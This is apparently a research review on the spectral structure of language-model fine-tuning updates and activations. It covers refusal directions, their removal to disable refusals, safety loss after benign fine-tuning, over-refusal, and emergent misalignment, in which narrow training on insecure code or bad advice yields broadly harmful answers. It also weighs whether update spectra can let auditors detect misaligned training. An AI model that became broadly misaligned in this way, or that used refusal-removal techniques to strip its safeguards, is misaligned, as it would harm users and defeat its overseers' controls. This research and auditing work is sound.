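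The conclusion that the tail is noise is too strong. The singular values of a large random matrix stay very close to their predicted positions, so pure noise of this size would score about 99% or more. A gap of 6 points is a clear departure from white noise, though either uneven noise or useful structure could cause it. Even a perfect fit to the noise prediction would not rule out many weak real directions.

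The share of energy below the noise edge also varied widely between matrices. Averaged over six settings, it was 93% in two types of MLP matrix and 10% in the attention output matrices. In the query matrices, which help determine where the model attends, it was 91% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama. Abro and Tahir suggest that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning might explain this difference, but haven't tested this.

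### Does it matter which directions go?

Deleting the tail also shrinks the update, which brings the model closer to its original state. To separate the two effects, Abro and Tahir compared a spectral cut with an even shrinkage, each of which left the update at about half its original size. They tested this in two of the 14 settings, on five benchmarks.

For Qwen trained on Winogrande, the spectral cut scored 81.5 and the even shrinkage 67.5. For Llama trained on medical questions, the scores were 90.4 and 72.8, but the updates were less closely matched in size, at 43% and 50% of the original. In these settings, the choice of directions mattered as well as the size of the update.

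The same experiment is also evidence that some of what falls below the Gavish–Donoho threshold is useful. The standard cut had left the two updates at 31% and 19% of their original size, so the size-matched versions had to keep more directions. These versions scored higher, at 81.5 against 72.6 for Qwen and 90.4 against 79.5 for Llama. This is not very surprising, because the threshold also rejects real directions that are too noisy to reconstruct well.

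The standard cut removes more than half of an update's energy, but the exact share is unclear. The cut leaves the update at 31% of its original size and so about 10% of its original energy, which means it removes about 90%. However, the figures for individual matrix types imply that only about 60% of the energy lies below the noise edge on average.

### Safety after benign fine-tuning

Both models could refuse harmful requests before this fine-tuning, and none of the new data concerned safety. In six settings, Abro and Tahir measured how often each model refused harmful requests and how often it failed to comply fully with safe requests that looked dangerous. The table gives percentages before fine-tuning, after it, and after the repair.

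| Model and task | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 / 75.5 / 84.0 | 8.0 / 3.6 / 5.6 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 / 84.5 / 87.5 | 7.6 / 4.4 / 6.8 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 / 79.0 / 84.0 | 7.6 / 4.0 / 5.2 |
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 / 81.0 / 94.5 | 2.8 / 0.8 / 1.2 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 / 100.0 / 97.0 | 2.8 / 15.6 / 4.0 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 / 99.5 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 4.4 / 1.2 |

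The repair recovered most of the lost refusals in every setting where fine-tuning had reduced them. When training on WikiQA, a question-answering task, made Qwen refuse too often, the repair also cut over-refusal from 15.6% to 4.0%. The recovery was smaller on a third test, which rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. Training Llama on Winogrande raised the rating from 0.048 to 0.140, and the repair reversed about half of that increase.

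These results are useful for repairing a model, but they are weak evidence that the deleted tail was noise. Ten of the twelve repaired scores in the table lie between the scores before and after fine-tuning, or equal the original score. Any method that shrinks the update would tend to produce this pattern, and Abro and Tahir give no safety results for interpolation. Small differences also mean little, since the same untouched Qwen model scored from 95.0% to 97.0% on harmful requests.

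The original weights already contained the refusal behaviour, and the repair removed part of a later, benign update. The experiment therefore can't show whether the update that first taught a model to refuse depends on its own weak directions.

### Shrinking the tail of a broad update

Wu and colleagues proposed Timber, an edit for updates from general post-training. It keeps the strongest directions, up to the update's entropy effective rank, and shrinks the rest, usually to a fifth of their strength. The effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff keeps nearly everything. Altaf found that Timber keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy in Qwen3-0.6B.

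Shrinking the remaining 1% had no measurable effect on accuracy, which stayed at 62.3% (±0.8 points) on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Deleting it made no clear difference on the first 300 problems. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, but Altaf measured a gain of 0.9, with an interval from −2.1 to +4.0. Altaf used a different prompt and a shorter answer limit, so this was not an exact replication.

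Altaf also tried a much lower cutoff, the stable rank, which keeps about an eighth of the directions in this model. The other directions hold 59% of the energy. Deleting them lowered GSM8K accuracy on the first 300 problems by 4.2 points (interval 1.4 to 6.9), from 63.4% to 59.3%.

Much of this loss may come from answers the model failed to complete. The share of samples with a final boxed answer fell from 96.5% to 90.6%, and at the model's usual accuracy, that many missing answers would lower the score by almost 4 points. Deleting most of the update's energy thus had a surprisingly small but real effect on mathematics.

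Halving the same directions instead of deleting them changed accuracy on the full test by +0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Altaf compared this with multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, which reduces it to the same size. That raised accuracy by 3.4 points (interval 2.4 to 4.5), so on GSM8K, shrinking the whole update evenly worked better than either halving or deleting those directions.

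The advantage did not carry over to GPQA-Diamond. Shrinking the directions below the stable rank to a fifth lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and a uniform shrinkage of the same size lowered it by 3.1. Timber's edits stayed within a point of the unedited model. The intervals for all these changes include zero, so the test doesn't separate the methods well.

### Truncation in model compression

Engineers ran into the same question in 2024 while trying to store many fine-tuned models in less space. Their approach was to store one copy of the base model and a compressed update for each fine-tuned model. Compressing an update by keeping only its strongest directions worked poorly.

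*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept only the strongest directions of the update that turns Llama 2-7B into its chat version. The base model scored 13.6% on GSM8K and the chat model 22.7%. With the top 16 directions of each matrix, the score was 7.1%, below the base model's. With 128 directions it was 17.8%, but conversation quality still fell from 6.56 to 5.68 on a ten-point scale.

Their alternative keeps the sign of every entry and one shared size per matrix, which takes about as much space as 128 directions. It scored 18.3% on GSM8K and 6.31 for conversation, and briefly tuning the sizes raised these scores to 20.2% and 6.47. If the entries of the update follow a normal distribution, this approximation has an error equal to 36% of the update's energy. That error, spread across the whole matrix, hurt the chat model's performance less than losing the tail did.

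Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, showed more directly that weaker directions matter. They fixed the storage budget and varied how precisely they stored each direction, so lower precision left room for more directions. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the budget allows 128 directions at 16 bits per number or about 683 at 3 bits. For a mathematics model that scored 55.2% on GSM8K before compression, the 16-bit version scored 43.3% and the 3-bit version 51.8%, so the extra directions far more than made up for the lost precision.

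The best scheme, which used more bits for stronger directions, reached 53.6% with about 1,000 directions, a quarter of the total. The weakest three quarters therefore added little, but the directions between the top 128 and the top 1,000 mattered. Across models for mathematics, code, chat and images, the average score fell from 53.5 to 47.8 with plain truncation, but only to 53.2 with the mixed-bit scheme.

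Ping and colleagues also tested the chat update on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The 7B base model scored 41.7%, the chat model 59.5%, and the truncated version 55.4%. Truncation thus preserved about three quarters of the gain, much as it did for the mathematics model. In the 13B model, it preserved almost all of the gain. SafetyBench does not test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

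### Can small or random components still matter?

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, studied complete weight matrices rather than updates. They deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from BERT, an older language model, either before or after fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions. BERT still reached its usual accuracy when they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, but accuracy fell sharply when they deleted it afterwards. The published 2025 version reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

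Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak directions of the original weight matrix W, and that pruning an aligned model could destroy its alignment. Fine-tuning after a deletion lets the network compensate for the damage, however, which weakens their evidence. The weak directions of W also differ from the weak directions of the update ΔW. The strongest direction of ΔW may act where W is weak, in which case deleting the small singular values of W could remove the strongest part of the update rather than its tail.

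One of their experiments with image classifiers bears more directly on the noise view. They trained a network with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when every layer was trained. They then deleted singular values from those two layers in both networks, removing 80% of their sum. The network with frozen layers dropped to chance accuracy, while the fully trained one still scored 50%.

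The frozen layers contained nothing learned, but the network depended on them because its later layers had adapted to their random output. An update's tail could become important in the same way, because all the layers change together during fine-tuning and later layers can come to rely on random changes in earlier ones.

### Do the results conflict?

The results look contradictory mainly because "the tail" refers to very different shares of the update. Altaf deleted the last 1% of the energy, and Ping and colleagues left out the weakest directions. Both results suggest that the far end of the tail is dispensable. The damage appears when a cut reaches directions in the middle of the spectrum. Abro and Tahir cut that deep, yet their models kept 97% of their performance on the training tasks.

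The type of training may explain the difference. Abro and Tahir taught capable models one narrow task, often with only two or four possible answers, and counted a return to earlier abilities as success. The mathematics update that Ping and colleagues compressed had to raise GSM8K accuracy from 11% to 55%. A few directions may be enough to change how a model answers multiple-choice questions, while a broad new skill may need hundreds. No experiment here varies the breadth of training while holding the model and the cut fixed, so this explanation is a guess.

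The most important missing control is to shrink the whole update evenly, on the same models, until it is the same size as the update left by the spectral cut. Abro and Tahir ran this control in only two of their 14 settings, neither of which tested safety. Altaf matched the size when shrinking the tail, but not when deleting the 59% of energy below the stable rank. The matching control for that deletion would multiply the whole update by about 0.64. If even shrinkage restored refusals as well as the spectral cut does, the safety results would not be evidence about the tail.

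A sharper test would replace the tail with a random one that has the same singular values. If the original tail is independent noise and the network has not adapted to it, the replacement should make no difference. Altaf randomised the directions of a whole update in this way, which ruined the model, but none of these studies has randomised the tail alone.

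## How many dimensions do the changes in a model's activations occupy?

Nakamura compared the activations of the base and aligned versions of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. On the harmful requests, 12 to 17 directions account for 95% of the energy of the activation shift between the two versions. The same data also give figures from 34 to 80, depending on the prompt format and whether the analyst subtracts an average first.

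### Four ways to form the difference

Aligned models take prompts in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's answer. Base models have no such format, so comparing an aligned model on formatted prompts with a base model on plain text mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of the format. Nakamura ran both models on both versions of every prompt and computed four differences in activations. The table gives the 95% energy rank of each difference on the harmful requests, averaged over layers.

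| Difference | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: aligned model with chat format − base model with plain text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Format-matched: both models with chat format | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Format only: aligned model with chat format − aligned model with plain text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Control-subtracted: format-matched shift − its average on harmless questions | 41 | 43 | 59 |

The naive rank is 3.9 times the format-matched rank in Llama, 2.0 times in Gemma and 2.2 times in Qwen. A likely cause is that Nakamura took activations at the last token of each prompt. Plain prompts end in many different words, while a chat format usually ends every prompt with the same marker, so the naive difference includes the variation among final words.

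Matching the format does not completely isolate the effect of alignment. The base model was not trained on these markers, so part of the matched shift may be its response to unfamiliar text. Subtraction cannot cleanly separate that response from the effect of alignment, because alignment fine-tuning largely trains the model to answer as an assistant when the markers appear.

### Recovering the refusal direction

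Matching the format corrects the rank, but the strongest direction of the difference is still only weakly related to refusal. Nakamura found that its cosine with the aligned model's refusal direction was 0.18 to 0.37 for the naive difference and 0.18 to 0.39 for the format-matched one. Random directions would give about 0.02. The strongest direction is mostly an average shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, so it isn't specific to safety.

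Subtracting the average shift on harmless questions removes this shared part. The cosine, averaged over layers, then rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. Qwen's best layer reached 0.80.

Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The average of the control-subtracted shifts is

(harmful − harmless, aligned model) − (harmful − harmless, base model)

where each term is a mean activation. The first bracket is the refusal direction itself. If the base model had the same mean activation on harmful and harmless requests, the average would equal the refusal direction exactly. Nakamura also used the same prompts for both estimates, so they share sampling error. The high cosines are therefore weak evidence that two independent methods have found the same direction.

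Subtracting the control also raises the rank, from 12 to 41 in Llama, because it removes much of the strong average shift. The format-matched difference is suited to measuring how concentrated the whole shift is, while the control-subtracted difference is suited to looking for a direction specific to harmful requests.

### What remains after removing the average

When Nakamura centred the format-matched matrix by subtracting the average shift on the harmful requests themselves, the 95% energy rank rose to 78 in Llama, 76 in Gemma and 80 in Qwen. Most of the concentration therefore comes from one direction in which the activations shift for nearly every prompt. With a cutoff of 80% instead of 95%, the uncentred rank in the middle layers was 1 for Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 for Qwen.

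The rise from 12 to 78 is so large partly because centring makes the 95% target stricter. Suppose the average shift holds 85% of the energy. Without centring, another 10 percentage points are enough to reach the target. With centring, the target is 95% of the remaining 15%, or 14.25 points, which brings the total to 99.25% of the original energy. The centred count therefore extends much further into the tail of low-energy directions.

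With 200 prompts, the centred rank cannot exceed 199. White noise in 4,096 dimensions would have a 95% energy rank of about 184, so a rank of 76 to 80 is clearly more concentrated, though white noise is an easy baseline to beat. Variation spread evenly over only 100 dimensions would give a rank of about 78 with the same number of prompts, whether it came from alignment, the subjects of the requests or a group of noisy coordinates.

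Nakamura tested the effect of sample size at one middle layer in two models. With 50, 100 and 200 prompts, the rank was 9, 16 and 17 in Llama, and 12, 22 and 24 in Gemma. The rank barely rose after 100 prompts, which is good evidence that the variation around the average shift is not just white noise, since white noise would have kept the rank rising. However, Nakamura ran this test only on the uncentred matrix, where the count stops at 95% of the total energy. Most of the directions in the centred count lie beyond that point, so the centred figure of 76 to 80 still needs its own test with more prompts, and a baseline from sign-flipped copies or a matched control.

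The bootstrap intervals don't fill this gap. Eight of the nine intervals Nakamura reports lie entirely below the full-sample estimate, as expected when resampling repeats prompts. In one layer of Qwen, the estimate is 49 and the interval is 34 to 38. Another Qwen layer has a rank of only 5, so the model's average of 16 hides large differences between layers.

### Harmless questions and ordinary concepts

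Other kinds of prompt also give low ranks, so a rank of 12 to 17 out of about 4,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. On the harmless questions, the format-matched shift had a 95% energy rank of 24 in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. Nakamura also measured ordinary contrasts, such as English against French and questions against statements, and found ranks of roughly 31 to 37 in the two models tested. Shifts on harmful requests were more concentrated than these, but only by a factor of 2.7 in Llama and 1.9 in Gemma.

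Nakamura concludes that low rank is a general property of concepts that models represent as directions, not a signature of safety training. The remaining gap may arise because the aligned models refused nearly all the harmful requests, and 200 prompts that lead to much the same reply should produce a more uniform shift than 200 questions with different answers. A set of harmless prompts that all call for one stock reply would test this.

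### Ten components of "misalignment information"

The choice of matrix matters even more in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026). Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that handles images and text, on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too. They report that ten principal components hold 60–70% of the "misalignment information", and conclude that the harmful behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

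However, they decomposed the fine-tuned model's raw activations, not the difference from the original model's activations. Raw activations contain everything the model represents about a prompt. If fine-tuning moved them by a fifth of their length, the squared length of the shift would be only about 4% of theirs, and the ten strongest components could consist almost entirely of structure that existed before fine-tuning.

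Gulati and Raval give no baseline. In white noise with 2,560 samples and 2,560 dimensions, ten directions would hold about 1.5% of the energy, so the activations are certainly not white noise, but neither are those of an untouched model. The relevant comparison is the original Gemma3-4B on the same prompts. Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 increased the misalignment score from 39 to 71 out of 100, yet the energy stayed concentrated in a few dimensions throughout. This would be expected if the components mainly describe the original model, which suggests that the original's activations are similarly concentrated.

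### One refusal direction or a cone of them?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) argued that one direction in a model's activations is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it largely disabled refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Each refusal direction is computed from a single model's activations, so the number of refusal directions is a separate question from the rank of the activation shift from fine-tuning.

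Even if one direction is enough, others might also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. They found cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone controlled refusal poorly, though this effect was weaker in larger Qwen models.

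A single mechanism can produce a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions. Suppose a model refuses whenever w·x is above a threshold, where x is the activation and w is one fixed direction. Adding to x any vector that has a positive cosine with w raises w·x, which makes refusal more likely. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w, so adding any of them, or any combination with positive weights, has this effect.

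Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that perpendicular directions may not be independent. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute their activations from the altered one, so the component along r can change there. For a perpendicular pair, they observed that removing either direction changed the component along the other in later layers.

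They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this criterion, each with a weaker effect on refusal than the last. In one model, several of these directions together had more effect than the usual refusal direction. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms.

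However, the single-threshold example could pass the same test. Its five directions need not interfere with one another, and their effects on w·x add up. Representational independence rules out one kind of interaction, but it doesn't establish that the directions have different functions. Better evidence would be selectivity, where changing one direction affects refusals of some requests and not others. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have made distinct mechanisms harder to find.

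Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably both induces and suppresses a behaviour, with little gain from adding more. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they found that this number was one, and that several distinct directions worked about equally well. This is compatible with both earlier results, since one direction can be enough even when others would also work.

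In Llama, only the two methods that keep the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts gave effective control. The third method, principal component analysis, subtracts that average first. The useful direction in this model therefore seems to be the average difference itself, which a centred analysis can discard.

Wang and colleagues got a different result for models instructed to refuse everything, where even five directions did not give reliable control. They conclude that refusal in general has a richer geometry than safety refusal, but their two experiments differ in method. They found the safety directions by comparing harmful and harmless prompts before the model answered, and the general ones by comparing completed refusals with helpful answers. The activation at the end of a refusal may contain little information about the decision to refuse, so control may have failed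 because they extracted the wrong directions.

### The directions that safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied the shift from a known round of safety training. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it further on 1,300 harmful prompts, including many jailbreaks, and 1,300 harmless ones, using either SFT or DPO. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it:

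h_after ≈ A·h_before + b

They then decomposed A − I, where I is the identity matrix. The vector b can account for an average shift, so A − I describes how the shift varies with the prompt.

After SFT, the energy rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around the twentieth and returned to 1 in the last. After DPO, it kept rising up to the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's pairs of preferred and rejected answers lead to more varied outputs. However, their appendix describes the SFT targets as labels marking each prompt as safe or unsafe. A simpler explanation is therefore that the final layer needs only one direction after SFT to distinguish the two labels.

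The exact ranks are uncertain because the fit is underdetermined. Each output of the map has 4,096 coefficients, but there were only 2,600 training prompts. Many maps with different singular values therefore fit the data equally well, and the rank depends on which one the fitting method returns.

The strongest direction predicted refusal well in later layers. Several smaller directions responded to typical features of jailbreaks, such as words that set up a fictional scene, mentions of ChatGPT in role-play, or a demand that the answer begin by agreeing to help. Removing one of these smaller directions weakened refusals of one family of jailbreaks but not the others. The cone experiments lack this kind of evidence, though it is a single case that Pan and colleagues examined in detail after inspecting the directions.

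They also offer a general argument that every direction in the space contributes to the training goal. They reason that removing a useless direction would leave the training loss unchanged, which would contradict the assumption that training had converged. But this is not a contradiction, because two models with the same loss can both be optimal even if one contains a useless direction. Some of the weaker directions could therefore still be noise, and each one needs its own test.

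### Different reasons for refusing

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on at least 32 prompts from the category and the mean activations on an equal number of benign prompts. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

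The typical cosine, near 0.5, is hard to interpret because most of the directions share the same benign prompts. If the means of two unrelated categories and the benign mean are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the benign mean meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of exactly 0.5. Pairs well above or below 0.5, such as those in the cluster of safety categories, are more informative.

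Despite these angles, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. At the strengths Joad and colleagues used for their main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and benign test prompts, whichever direction they added. They describe the directions as one shared control for whether the model refuses, and say the directions differ mainly in how the model words the refusal. For example, a direction derived from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it is not human.

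A ceiling effect limits this comparison, because the directions' effects can't differ much once a model refuses nearly everything. In Qwen and Llama, the direction for incomplete requests produced clearly fewer refusals than most others at the same strength. The effects also differed much more when Joad and colleagues removed the directions than when they added them, so the idea of a single control fits only the results from adding them.

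They then looked for a common structure with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features recurred across the categories, but many others appeared in only one or a few. The features most associated with refusal in each category could largely reconstruct that category's direction, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. This suggests that the directions are different mixtures of partly shared features, which would explain how they can differ but have similar effects.

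### Over-refusal

Refusing safe requests, or over-refusal, may involve more directions than correct refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives the example of a model that won't classify the sentiment of a question about killing someone. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in activations during over-refusals than during correct refusals.

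The samples were small, and there was no noise baseline. There were 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, and 75 correct refusals, although the published counts by task add up to 104. The difference in sample size probably isn't the cause, since a smaller sample normally gives a lower component count. But these were raw activations, so the components reflect everything that varied between the prompts, not only refusal.

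Maskey and colleagues later used a larger set of 3,725 prompts and computed a refusal direction for each task. The table gives the share of each set of directions that a single best direction captures.

| Model | Over-refusal | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The gap is large only in Llama. Sampling error may explain part of it, because all but one of the tasks had fewer than 20 over-refusals in the Llama data, and noise makes directions look more varied than they are. In all three models, one direction summarises correct refusals fairly well.

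The wording of the training data can also change these counts. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on more varied openings for its refusals can raise their stable rank, measured from activations just before the model produces its first word. If every refusal begins the same way, a single direction may be enough to select that beginning, even if the model has many separate reasons for refusing.

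### Three counts

Much of the dispute over the dimension of refusal comes from comparing three different quantities.

| Count | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that vary | Energy rank, compared with a noise baseline and a matched control | 12 to 17 in Nakamura's uncentred shifts, 76 to 80 after centring |
| Directions that can be told apart | Differences between categories, compared with differences between repeated samples of one category | Eleven category directions in Joad and colleagues, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 |
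| Directions that affect behaviour independently | Selective effects on different kinds of request | One jailbreak-specific direction in Pan and colleagues |

None of these counts determines the others. Activations can vary strongly along a direction that represents only the subject of a prompt and has no influence on refusal. In Llama, for instance, removing the second-strongest direction of Nakamura's shift had almost no effect on refusals. A direction with little variance can still matter if later layers are sensitive to it, and two directions that are easy to tell apart can contribute to the same decision.

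Sampling error can make two estimates of the same direction differ, so comparisons between directions must allow for it. Suppose the true difference between the harmful and benign means is half as long as the typical distance from one prompt's activation to its class mean. Two independent estimates of its direction, each from 32 prompts per class, would then have a cosine of about 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 between the estimated directions for two categories would therefore be no evidence that the true directions differ, while a cosine of 0.2 would be strong evidence.

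Independent effects are the hardest to count. Five directions can each cause refusal without having independent effects, as in the single-threshold model above. An experiment would have to vary the directions separately and in combination, at strengths well below the point where the model refuses everything, and record which kinds of request each one affects. If all the directions changed refusals in the same proportions across categories, one control would explain the data. If the proportions differed reliably on new prompts, the number of distinct patterns would give a lower bound on the number of independent controls.

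## Can the spectrum of an update show that a model was trained to misbehave?

An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model rarely has labelled examples of it misbehaving, and may not know which misbehaviour to look for. Gupta proposes examining the singular values of the weight update instead, which takes a short calculation and no labels. This test relies on the assumption that training a model to misbehave concentrates the update in a few directions, while benign training of the same size spreads it over many. But benign updates are concentrated too, and much of the evidence about misaligned ones comes from experiments that fixed the rank in advance.

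### The critical rank

Gupta models an update as white noise plus r real directions, each of which stands out only if its strength θ exceeds the usual threshold √γ. For a direction with singular value β in a matrix whose longer side is p, θ = β²/(pσ²). Let τ be the sum of the strengths of all the real directions. If they are equally strong, each has strength τ/r, so they stand out only when

r < τ/√γ

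The right-hand side is the critical rank. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, γ is 1, so the critical rank is τ. One of Gupta's illustrative values, τ = 16, corresponds to 0.39% of the noise energy. This energy produces a singular value of 272σ if it is all in one direction, far above the noise edge of 128σ. It produces singular values of 136σ, still above the edge, if it is divided equally among 8 directions, and none above the edge if it is divided equally among 16 or more. In an 11,008-by-4,096 matrix, the critical rank for the same τ is 26.

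An uneven split is easier to detect because its strongest direction has a strength of more than τ/r. So a high-rank update can still produce a spike if one of its directions is strong enough.

The formula also assumes that r is small. If the real directions have 4.5% as much energy as the noise, the formula gives a critical rank of about 184. Forner and colleagues' correction for many equally strong directions lowers this estimate to about 100.

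The updates being compared should be the same size, since the effects of longer training could otherwise be mistaken for those of misaligned training. Rescaling them to the same total energy, as Gupta suggests, doesn't help, because multiplying a matrix by a constant scales its noise and its real directions equally and so changes neither τ nor any rank measure. The training itself has to produce updates of equal size. Even then, τ may differ, since it depends on how much of the energy is noise.

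### Benign updates have spikes too

In the measurements by Altaf and by Abro and Tahir, ordinary fine-tuning also left tens to hundreds of directions per matrix above the noise edge. An auditor who treated any such direction as a warning would flag nearly every fine-tuned model.

This rules out the simplest version of the test, but a comparative version could still work. Misaligned updates might have stronger or fewer spikes than benign updates of the same size. Gupta describes this comparison, at matched energy, as the measurement the whole approach depends on, but none of the studies discussed here makes it. Altaf's controls, for example, included no model trained to misbehave.

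### Emergent misalignment

The case that misaligned updates are concentrated rests mainly on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the reported rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48.

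Gupta cites three findings that this behaviour is low-dimensional. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues induced the behaviour with a single rank-1 adapter. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found one activation direction whose removal eliminated most of the misbehaviour. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025), Arturi and colleagues found that weight updates from different harmful tasks share a low-dimensional subspace.

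A low-dimensional effect in the activations doesn't imply a low-rank update. In Soligo and colleagues' models, the activation direction and the adapter's direction in weight space were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.04. Nadaf found a similar separation in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing a small subspace from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. Removing the same small subspace from the weight gradients also had no effect, with misalignment rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. Removing it from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so that intervention did not isolate the broad misbehaviour.

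How similar the directions in different misaligned models appear depends on the measurement. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between independently trained models, against 0.11 for a null comparison. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after a correction for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. The largest corrected cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on insecure code.

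Benign training can also move activations along the same main direction. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.46% for the safe answers. Both kinds of training moved activations along a shared axis, and in Llama the shift from safe answers was 72% as large as the shift from dangerous ones. A nearly one-dimensional shift is therefore not specific to misalignment.

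### Why adapters cannot test the claim

The developer caps an adapter's rank before training, so a rank-1 adapter has rank 1 whether it was trained on good or bad advice. Its update has no noise bulk, so there is no bulk edge for a real direction's singular value to exceed. The spectrum of a higher-rank adapter can show how evenly it uses its r directions, but not whether training would have used hundreds more without the cap. Gupta accepts this and says the test needs full fine-tuning.

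The rank-1 result therefore shows only that one direction per adapted matrix can be enough, as it was for teaching GPT-3 to write database queries. Adapters of different ranks can also differ in strength. In the setup in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the scaling factor under the usual LoRA formula is 128 times as large for the rank-1 adapter as for the rank-32 adapter.

Experiments that vary the adapter's rank instead test whether restricting an update makes misalignment more likely. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Cundy hypothesised that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training amplifies a misaligned persona the model already has. Under this hypothesis, very small adapters would learn too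 little to show the effect, and very large ones could learn the skill directly.

Misalignment did peak at intermediate ranks, around 50, but the average rate was only about 2%, and two questions produced most of the effect. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which the hypothesis does not explain. Above rank 192, memory limits forced a switch to 4-bit weights, so weight precision changed along with rank.

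Drake and Eberstadt found no intermediate peak in a related 32-billion-parameter model. Here "all weights" means full fine-tuning on the same insecure code.

| Rank of the update | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly misaligned answers | 10.4% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The main comparison in the same paper gives 3.4% at rank 32, so small differences between neighbouring ranks may not be meaningful. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also showed no decline, with rates at or below about 2% at every rank. For the larger model, the table supports part of Cundy's explanation. However, a tight limit on rank seems to have made that model misaligned, whereas an audit using Gupta's test depends on the reverse, that misaligned training produces a low-rank update when rank is not limited.

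Drake and Eberstadt provide more direct evidence about unrestricted training. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. They then kept only the strongest directions of the harmful update. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, and came close to its full level by 256 directions. They call the update distributed and high-rank.

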